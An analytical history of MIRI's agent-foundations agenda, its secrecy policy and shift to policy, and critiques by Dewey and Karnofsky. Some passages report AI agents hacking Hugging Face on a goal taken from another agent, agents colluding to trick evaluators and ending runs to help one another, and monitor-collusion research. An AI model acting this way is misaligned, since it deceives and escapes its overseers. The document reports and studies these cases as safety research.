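The main practical difference was in hiring. For Agent Foundations, MIRI had needed an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its taste in problems. It now believed good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up its research. MIRI was very confident about the new directions in 2018. Soares wrote, "None of us expect this research to die soon."

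### Research that stayed inside MIRI

At first MIRI planned to keep the new projects private until at least late 2017. By the time of the 2018 update, it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would not release results unless it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

One reason was that a better understanding of optimisation might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers. If a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, the computer gives a square root between 1.97 and 2.03. This shows how large an error could be but doesn't make the computer any faster, so an alignment idea of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory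 cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

Soares also said that researchers, including himself, had been holding back from ideas whose risks they had not thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Explaining unfinished ideas also took time, and Soares doubted outsiders would gain much from them. He compared MIRI's research to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his work on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later turned that work into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those.

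MIRI admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder for MIRI to recruit and judge new researchers, and people elsewhere could not build on its results. MIRI would get less outside scientific feedback, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. MIRI still expected its research to go significantly faster overall.

Outsiders could not check this research the way the external reviewer had checked the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence*. It may have needed outside checking even more, because MIRI had few practical demonstrations that the research was succeeding. Soares wrote that, for now, people would have to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments.

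Demski later disagreed with MIRI about how secrecy affects the speed of research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that this seemed to slow it down significantly. He was also unsure what was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something important in secret. His experience doesn't settle whether secrecy slowed the work, since nobody can know how fast the same projects would have gone in public.

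The cost in donations did not appear immediately. MIRI received its largest Open Philanthropy grant in February 2020, more than a year after announcing the policy. But the secrecy was still causing complaints years later. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent in the last several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader wanted at least to know how many hours they had taken and whether they were still active.

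### The 2017 work "largely failed"

At the end of 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress on the new directions, although it was disappointed with its concrete results. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts on it.

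Soares did not know whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. A better team trying something similar could succeed if MIRI's mistakes were the cause, but not if the theory was wrong. Outsiders had not seen the research, so they could not help work out which explanation was right.

MIRI stopped the research partly because it was slow. Soares thought the project was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and that it was better to look for one that might finish in time. This would be a reason to stop even if the theory was sound, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for it.

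Some of the staff on the projects left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI considered hosting a wider range of approaches, exploring and then committing to an entirely new one, or reusing parts of the 2017 work in a new plan. Its leaders were still as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others.

#### Agent Foundations work continued

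MIRI kept up its mathematical research after the announcement. Most of its other work was also private by default, but MIRI named two public results from 2020 as its most interesting. Both continued lines of thought from the Agent Foundations agenda.

The first was Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, which treated the boundary between an agent and the world, a given in AIXI, as a choice made by whoever describes the situation. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of things the agent might do, a set *E* of ways its environment might be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. It is like a table with a row for each action, a column for each environment, and a possible world in each cell.

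For example, a person may take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it may rain or stay dry. The table has a row for each choice and a column for each kind of weather, which gives four possible worlds. The person can make sure they have an umbrella, because they have one in both worlds in the row for taking it. They can't make sure the day is dry, because each row contains a world where it rains. Another table could arrange the same four worlds with a different part of the situation as the agent. Garrabrant used these tables to define when one agent is part of another, and to study how an agent's choices unfold over time.

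The second result was *infra-Bayesianism*, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Suppose every second digit in a long string is 0, and the other digits come from a process too complicated for the reasoner to model. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to the whole string. If all of them are wrong about the complicated digits, the usual guarantees do not apply, even though half of the string is easy to predict.

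An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. The reasoner chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. This lets it benefit from the pattern without knowing anything about the other digits. A similar problem prompted the internal reviewer's objection to the Bayes-optimal assumption in *Asymptotic Convergence*.

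The *Optimal Predictors* draft, one of the items from the 2016 review, also seems to have developed into a paper by Kosoy and Appel that the *Journal of Applied Logics* published in 2020.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It supported Agent Foundations and the research directions it had started in 2017 on a smaller scale, talked with other people working on AI risk, and helped set up a shared office for organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which was meant to collect stories annotated with the thinking behind them, as training data for language models. It later shut the project down.

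The search did not turn up a technical plan that MIRI's leaders had much hope in. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he could not see a way out through hard work alone. According to its year-end update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023, and $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it had reduced its ambitions for alignment research.

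MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive that year, explained the new strategy in January 2024. The main goal was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless or malicious users. Communications would support that goal, and research would probably come third. If governments were not ready to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

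Bourgon gave several reasons. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in late 2022 and early 2023, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. These staff now thought it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI had also become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

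Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the site's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking for each guest's probability of doom.

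Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that the other plans MIRI knew of were even less likely to. Turning to policy was a big change from 2018, when MIRI had said that it was focusing only on alignment research and that outreach was not one of its strengths.

MIRI's forecasts of when AGI would arrive had changed much less. Bensinger recalled that around 2016 or 2017, various people at MIRI had moved their median estimates to between 2030 and 2040, and that these had not shifted much since. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years away, or about 2032. That was still within the old range, but MIRI had used up six or seven of the years it had hoped to spend on research.

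In a note published with Bourgon's explanation, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities. This person accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. They wanted MIRI to hire more researchers who ran experiments and to do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards. They thought MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations could help it produce theories for this work. They also expected more from persuading AI laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from new regulation within one to three years.

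### The parting with the Agent Foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they had grown more doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough, and had moved on to other priorities.

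MIRI's leaders had considered asking the team to work on something else. They had also considered making it an independent group that MIRI would host legally and financially, with separate funds, as it had done for AI Impacts. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense", and didn't explain what was wrong with either alternative. It praised the team for some "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at what MIRI considered one of the most crucial problems facing humanity.

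A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not support research on problems that someone needed to solve during the pause. Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. He still thought it was better for the work to exist than not, and said MIRI continued to sponsor some alignment research. Bensinger works in communications at MIRI, but his forum profile says his comments give his own views unless he indicates otherwise.

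His answer did not fully explain why a pause would not restore that hope, but another part of the January strategy may help explain it. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to first find ways to make people more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to those people. Someone with this view would see less reason to fund alignment theory now, even if a pause gave researchers decades to work on it.

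A lack of money probably did not force MIRI into the decision. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough to last just over two years.

In August 2024 Demski wrote, more bluntly than the newsletter had, that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applications for grants and jobs. He had not yet found funding, so he asked readers for monthly donations.

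Demski planned to continue Agent Foundations research, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI had told him it was better than switching to something else. His main interest was still trust between an agent and its successors. He wanted to know when an AI system that can change itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and when people can justifiably trust a system more intelligent than they are.

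### MIRI's work in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, MIRI planned to hire more communications specialists and technical governance researchers, and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Its Technical Governance Team had already sent the US government comments on AI models that anyone can download and on how public agencies should buy AI, and had responded to a United Nations report on governing AI.

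Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has since advertised jobs to build on the book's success, and in early 2026 it promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary due out that March. MIRI also works on how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to halt or limit AI development, for which they would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what people are using them for.

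## Were the critics right about the agenda's relevance?

Open Philanthropy's advisers and Dewey made three claims about highly reliable agent design (HRAD) that people often treat as one. They doubted that the theory would describe the AI systems developers built or that it would make those systems safer, and they expected other approaches to do better. As of late 2026, they look right that the theory would not describe these systems and mostly right that it would not make them safer, though one branch of the work has become more useful than they expected. The other approaches have done better than HRAD, but they haven't made the strongest systems safe.

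### What developers built

The advisers had the least hope for the agenda if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. That period ends in 2036, and people can still disagree about whether today's AI is transformative. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, reports that by May 2026 AI could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. The leading systems are large neural networks, trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. No leading developer is known to have based such a system on MIRI's theories of logical uncertainty or decision-making.

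This should lower Dewey's estimate that HRAD had a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI, because much of that came from the possibility that such AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Suppose he gave that possibility 20%, and thought HRAD would apply in three quarters of those cases and one eighth of the others. Then

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25

Someone who learns that advanced AI resembles the machine learning of 2017 is left with a probability of 12.5%. The split is invented, but the probability falls under any split that fits Dewey's description.

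The critics deserve only some credit for this forecast, because MIRI shared much of it. Soares never expected practical AI to run on logic, and in 2017 MIRI decided that advanced AI would probably resemble existing systems. MIRI and its critics mainly disagreed about whether basic research could change what people built. So far it has not, and MIRI's attempt to find a different foundation largely failed.

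### Attempts to apply the theory

Dewey had found no case of anyone using this kind of theory to explain or fix a fault in a real system. Since then, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) has come closest, with a language-model training method based on a simulated trader, an idea related to logical induction.

A language model might give a claim a probability of 70% in a yes-or-no question but 50% in a multiple-choice test. A trader betting against the model at those odds could sell it a share in the claim for 70 cents, buy one back for 50 cents, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy measured how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a few related statements. The guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit staked in models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

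Dragonevskiy also showed how ordinary training can produce such gaps. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. More data won't close the gap, because the model already predicts the text correctly, so the training has to penalise the difference directly.

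Training the model against the trader cut the trader's profit from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation about a hundredfold. Half of these runs ended in uninformative answers, which Dragonevskiy fixed by also training the model to match its probabilities to the facts.

This is close to what Dewey asked for. It also avoids the reviewers' objection to asymptotic guarantees, since the trader bets against the answers the model gives now. But logical induction deserves only part of the credit, because using bets to test whether beliefs are consistent goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. The models were also small, and the largest had become almost certain of most of its answers, which makes consistency easier to achieve. The method did nothing to stop models from making false statements.

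*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) connects current models to another part of the agenda by presenting a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's ideal forecaster. The paper uses this result to choose which worked examples to show a model, preferring those the model predicts with low confidence. This made models, especially smaller ones, better at sorting texts into categories. But the rule doesn't explain why a model makes a particular mistake, so Dewey's doubt about descriptions of this kind still stands.

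AI companies have done little with the theory. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists only two papers under "safety by design", where it discusses agent foundations.

### Four arguments for the research

Whether HRAD could make AI safer depends on how it was supposed to help, and its supporters gave different answers. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts these answers into four arguments and collects the replies.

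| Argument | What the research would provide | Main replies |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, with no claim to be the most important safety research | It might speed up AI more than it helps safety |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of reasoning and agency, even without an exact theory | Other research reduces confusion too, and an inexact theory may not help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to use |
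| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one nobody understands | The same as for precise specification |

Incidental utility is the modest argument. The other three all include the claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research.

Deep learning has weakened the argument about precise specification more than the other arguments for the agenda. A theory for building agents from the ground up helps only if someone builds them that way, and the leading developers do not. The argument could become important again if governments halted AI development for decades, as MIRI now wants, because developers would then have time to start over.

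The prediction argument still holds in principle, since a theory of all agents would also cover trained networks, but it is the most demanding of the arguments. Rice and Manheim knew of no MIRI researcher who had made it, though the AI safety researcher John Wentworth had. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict a gas's behavior without tracking every molecule.

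A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, goes a little way towards this. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments, each of which works on only one type of patient. An experimenter varies the share of patients who are of the first type. If the agent switches to the first treatment once that share passes one third, it must be acting as if that treatment is twice as effective on its type of patient as the second is on the other type. By repeating such experiments, the experimenter can reconstruct the agent's picture of causes and effects without looking inside it.

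This would work on a trained network if the network chose nearly as well as possible under every change the experimenter made. But the experimenter has to know the agent's goal in advance, because otherwise the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. The goal is also what a developer worried about misalignment most needs to find out.

MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Yudkowsky compared alignment without it to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. Deep learning has not removed the confusion. Researchers can measure how long a task an AI agent can complete, but Levine is still asking for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure them in an AI system. This suggests that MIRI was asking real questions. It doesn't show that people must answer them before they can make AI safe, or that studying ideal reasoners is a good way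 to answer them.

The best evidence for incidental utility comes from the work on programs that read each other's code. Many safety methods use one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) treats collusion as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In its experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. Developers could therefore make collusion harder by limiting what a system and its monitor can learn about each other.

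These experiments used a simple game, so they don't show how large the effect would be in trained models. Still, this is a practical question about today's AI that grew out of MIRI's work on decision theory, which the 2016 review barely covered. So the review's sample probably made the agenda look less relevant than it was.

### How well training has worked

Dewey was about 75% confident that other safety research was more promising, mainly because he hoped people could train AI systems to reason in ways they approve of. Developers now do part of this by training models on human writing and then on people's preferences between answers, and some add training to shape a model's character. The resulting systems can usually work out what someone wants from an ordinary request, an ability that Christiano's argument about the "crater" depended on. Many also write out their reasoning, so people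 can check it.

But developers have added a training stage that rewards a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming, however it reaches them. This works against Dewey's proposal that people approve the steps, so today's systems are not a clean test of it.

AI agents have also misbehaved seriously. In July 2026, some hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Levine, hundreds of agents adopted this goal from another agent, and no human had given it to them. Duclaux and colleagues cite accounts by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents worked together to trick the evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

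Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to study the hack, which shows an advantage of systems that think in human language. This advantage may not last. Levine reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *AI safety research highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the advocacy group ARI, was similarly mixed about the previous year. Researchers had improved their methods for handling unwanted behaviour, but frontier models showed more signs of abilities that could make safety tests less reliable.

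The agents at Hugging Face seem to have understood what people wanted, since an agent that tries to trick an evaluator probably has a fair idea of what the evaluator is looking for. This fits Christiano's expectation that trouble was more likely to come from a mistake in the training framework than from a poor model of human wishes. It also fits the list of failures Soares gave Dewey in 2017, which included systems with a reason to mislead their programmers. Both sides anticipated this danger, so the incident does little to show which was right.

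Dewey's judgement holds up as a comparison. Training has given developers methods that work much of the time on their current systems, while they use nothing from HRAD. The comparison is a little unfair, because far more people have worked on training. It also sets a low standard, since MIRI expected the alternatives to fail and thought its own work might not be finished in time. The evidence so far does not rule this out.

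### MIRI's reading of the same facts

Someone who agrees with MIRI can accept that the theory doesn't fit today's AI and see this as a reason to worry about the AI. On this view, the critics correctly predicted that developers would ignore the theory, and the developers are making the mistake Soares warned about.

Jeremy Gillen, who works with several former MIRI researchers, makes a similar case in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He writes that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them, but AI developers cannot. Levine also calls current AI "illegible", because even its engineers often can't follow its thinking except by reading what it writes.

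This is a strong complaint about how people build AI, but a weaker defence of HRAD. It has the same gap as the original agenda, since developers may need to understand their systems without needing this particular theory. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks also seek understanding, and they work on systems that exist. The argument also makes the agenda hard to test, because if its supporters treat a poor fit with real systems as evidence that people need it, no fact about those systems can count against it.

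### Agent foundations outside MIRI

The researchers who left MIRI in 2024 had trouble finding a new organisation to work in. A group called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several of them but received relatively little. Demski and Garrabrant have since joined Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni in a team at an organisation called Resolution, which plans to continue "in the spirit of" the MIRI team and to hire more people.

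Kosoy's related programme, a mathematical theory of learning agents, has about three full-time researchers. Its funders include the British government's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is therefore still funding some research descended from the MIRI agenda it doubted in 2016.

The field remains small. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad described plans for a five-day conference in March 2026 for about 35 people, with logical induction among the topics. It expected 150 to 200 people at ILIAD, its broader August conference on the mathematics of alignment. Matt Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, which will use the theory behind AIXI to strengthen the case that superintelligent AI is dangerous and to develop possible safeguards.

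Much of the recent work is about concepts. Two models may predict the same events equally well while using different internal quantities. Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out conditions under which the quantities in one model must translate into those in the other, and Eisenstat's theory of "condensation" addresses a similar question. In *Understanding trust project update*, Demski writes that most of his hope rests on Eisenstat's theory. He wants to define ideas such as agency and corrigibility so that they still make sense after an AI system changes its basic concepts. The diamond-making agent in MIRI's original agenda faced the same problem.

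This research could apply to trained networks more directly than the 2016 papers did, because a network also has internal concepts that people want to translate. But nobody seems to have used it yet to find a safety problem in a leading model. The British institute, UK AISI, starts from the networks themselves. Its Alignment Project asks researchers to study, for example, which training methods and network designs push a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. This is closer to what the internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had recommended, which was theory about existing systems.

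#### Help from AI that proves theorems

MIRI gave up on Agent Foundations because results were slow to come, and AI that can prove hard theorems might speed them up. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, argues that theorists should prepare lists of questions and write their definitions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The writer, an undergraduate, tried to start this work and found that nobody had defined many of the necessary objects in Lean, including Nash equilibria, a basic concept in game theory. The project soon became too big for one person.

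Duclaux and colleagues have now done this for programs that reason about each other, with some help from generative AI. They also settled an open question about two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so it also turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. If DupocBot found the first proof, it would cooperate, and the second proof's conclusion would be false. A sound logic can't prove anything false, so DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and it defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates and DupocBot exploits it.

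Proofs checked by computer would also have caught the gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence*. But early experience with AI on less well-defined problems was poor. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one theorist wrote that language models were good at finding known results and sometimes completed dense proofs, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. When asked about newer models, a participant replied that it was too early to say. Levine reports that AI systems now help discover and prove mathematical results, and that their output often includes a proof a computer can check. Proving things may therefore be less of an obstacle for theorists than it was.

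Deciding what to prove may be harder than proving it. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* accepted its theorems but could not see why its conditions were the right ones, and proving theorems faster would not have answered that. Yudkowsky, too, thought most of the value lay in stating problems clearly. AI could also help with this by quickly working out the consequences of a definition, so that researchers can drop the bad ones. But the same abilities help developers build stronger AI, which may leave theorists fewer years to work even if they get more done in each.

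### Evidence that would favour each side

The best evidence for MIRI would be a result from its agenda that predicted a dangerous failure in a trained system before ordinary tests found it. A method such as Dragonevskiy's would be some evidence if it worked on the largest models and made them more honest as well as more consistent. It would also help MIRI's case if the same kinds of deception kept returning in more capable models after developers had corrected them, and a theory of agents explained why.

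The critics' case would strengthen most if AI systems became much more capable while their failures became rarer and easier to correct, without developers using anything like HRAD. It would also strengthen if researchers learned to identify a network's goals by studying the network directly, since this would be another way to get much of the understanding MIRI wanted.

More accidents with trained systems would count against Dewey's hopes for the alternatives, but they would not show that HRAD could have prevented the accidents. To show that, someone would have to apply the theory to the systems involved. Dewey said in 2017 that this kind of attempt was most likely to change his mind.

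## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and what MIRI changed after it

MIRI had dealt with a critical grantmaker before the 2016 review. In May 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on the forum LessWrong. He explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. The institute replied publicly within about two months and said which criticisms it accepted.

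Readers had asked GiveWell about the institute often enough that Karnofsky wrote a short GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit*, in 2010. He then interviewed Jasen Murray and others who worked there (Karnofsky, 2011). He also debated the institute's ideas in a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011).

Karnofsky thanked nine people for comments on a draft of the 2012 critique, noting that they did not necessarily agree with him. Amodei and Beckstead, who were among them, later took part in the 2016 review, so the two assessments were not entirely independent.

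### A theory nobody could test first

The institute hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, or to give others the theory to build one. Such a system would be far more capable than people and have a goal in reasonable harmony with what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built one, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought that switching it on would still be more than 90% likely to lead to disaster.

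The safety argument could contain a mistake, or it could be valid but define safety in a way that missed what the programmers meant. The programmers' values could prove catastrophic in a way they had not foreseen. Even with the right goal, the system could have a flawed picture of the world, which might become apparent only after it had changed a great deal. Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs or the definitions behind them after decades of practice.

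Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But a team with an independent 56% chance of avoiding each of these four errors would avoid all four only about 10% of the time. His underlying point was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. The institute's plan seemed to him to depend on getting an untested theory right the first time.

### Tools and agents

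Karnofsky thought powerful AI would be safer if used as a "tool" rather than as an agent. An agent, in his sense, works out which action would score highest and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result, along with the likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. It isn't designed to bring about any particular journey, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

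Since most software can run this way, Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could too. People could then use a very capable tool to work out how to build a safe agent, which might make all the earlier theory unnecessary. He considered the objection that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a person that reckless would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so it would be better to work on security measures to stop them.

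He also thought the theory would probably be irrelevant, because specialised AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet. He thought good behaviour might come with competence. As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

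Dewey raised similar doubts about relevance in his 2017 post, but Karnofsky's conclusion was harsher. He thought the institute's theory would either have no effect on the risk of human extinction or increase it.

#### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a tool sounds safe only as long as people describe it in ordinary English. For a hard problem, a tool could not check every possible plan and would need a clever way to find good ones. He gave the example of Rubik's cube, where researchers needed about thirty years to show that some positions take at least 20 moves and to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

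Users might also be unable to check the tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could confirm by hand that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might respond by making the tool choose whatever answer left the user with the most accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and close. If the patient despairs and dies by suicide, the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

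Yudkowsky also disputed that most software works like Google Maps. He noted that cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and that trading programs place orders in microseconds. His main conclusion was that a tool would need the same kind of safety specialist as an agent. He compared this to sales expertise, which someone could apply at a banana company as well as at an orange company.

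Karnofsky responded with a more exact proposal based on AIXI. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it in readable form, and people would adjust the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI models the world with programs whose inner workings nobody can interpret, so nobody knew how to give it a goal beyond its own inputs, even in a very simple universe. He had already included this problem, known as the problem of the diamond-making agent, in a talk before Karnofsky's question, but the exchange showed why MIRI thought it mattered even to people who wanted only a tool.

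This is a strong answer for AIXI, but developers built AI differently. Early language models mostly answered questions and left people to decide what to do, and no one had to write out the models' goals as a formula. These models were closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Yudkowsky's. Developers have since turned them into agents, including the ones that hacked Hugging Face. The institute had predicted that people would have strong incentives to do this.

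### What the institute admitted about itself

The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about the organisation. He wrote that it lacked impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters were the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement in which either agreed with its specific views. He also wrote that it had passed up chances to test itself, for example by developing a commercially successful product, and that its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. His last criticism was that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

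Karnofsky advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. He thought withholding money from the institute would do more for its mission than donating.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft of the critique and told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing by the institute. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. He then went through the critique point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

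| Karnofsky's criticism | The institute's answer | Related changes |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous, and a tool would be safer | Rejected: not trying to build Friendly AI would be worse, and tools have hidden dangers too | None |
| The theory would probably be irrelevant | Rejected: specialists would also judge which research was likely to stay relevant | None |
| Its public arguments were weak | Accepted in part: they were often vague | More explanatory writing, some of it already published |
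| It lacked impressive endorsements | Accepted: it had not tried very hard to get them | Muehlhauser said it was starting to try |
| It avoided outside tests | Accepted in part: tests were important, but commercial products would be a distraction | More peer-reviewed papers, planned before the critique |
| It overrated its own rationality | Accepted in part | One of Muehlhauser's reasons for helping to launch the Center for Applied Rationality |
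| It spent most of its time on things other than AI theory | Rejected: it first had to find money and mathematicians | Research became its main activity in 2013 |
| It had let a large theft happen | Accepted | Court judgments against two former employees, fewer bank accounts and regular checks |

Muehlhauser was even blunter in the comments on the critique. He wrote that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping were "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky had suggested that the improvements depended on extra funding, but Muehlhauser replied that a lack of money had not been the barrier to many of them.

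He rejected the advice to withhold donations. He thought it was easier to reform the institute than to start a new organisation, and that the remaining reforms would cost money.

### Reforms that came before the critique

Muehlhauser joined the staff in September 2011 and became executive director that November. Most of the reforms he listed in reply to Karnofsky dated from this period, so the 2012 critique cannot have caused them. *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*, an update from late 2011, mentions that staff were already keeping work logs, and Karnofsky acknowledged in the critique that the new leaders were working on some of his complaints.

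Karnofsky's earlier criticism might have contributed to the reforms. He had complained about endorsements and feedback in an interview in February 2011, before the reforms began. At the end of that year, a donor brought up the interview in the discussion of *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). Muehlhauser replied that Murray had not represented the institute well, and that it had since published a strategic plan. The interview was evidently still affecting how donors saw the institute, but this doesn't show that the institute wrote the plan because of it.

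The critique put some pressure on the institute over its accounts. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a reader said that a friend studying accounting had heard about the theft and said he would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser answered that he was interviewing bookkeepers to make an audit possible, and he offered to set aside donations for one. The hiring had already started, so even here the critique may have added urgency more than it changed the plan.

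The biggest change was the sale of the Singularity Summit in December 2012. The institute called it the biggest shift in its operations since 2006, in a newsletter posted by Helm, its director of development. The sale let the institute concentrate on research, as Karnofsky had said an organisation with its goals should.

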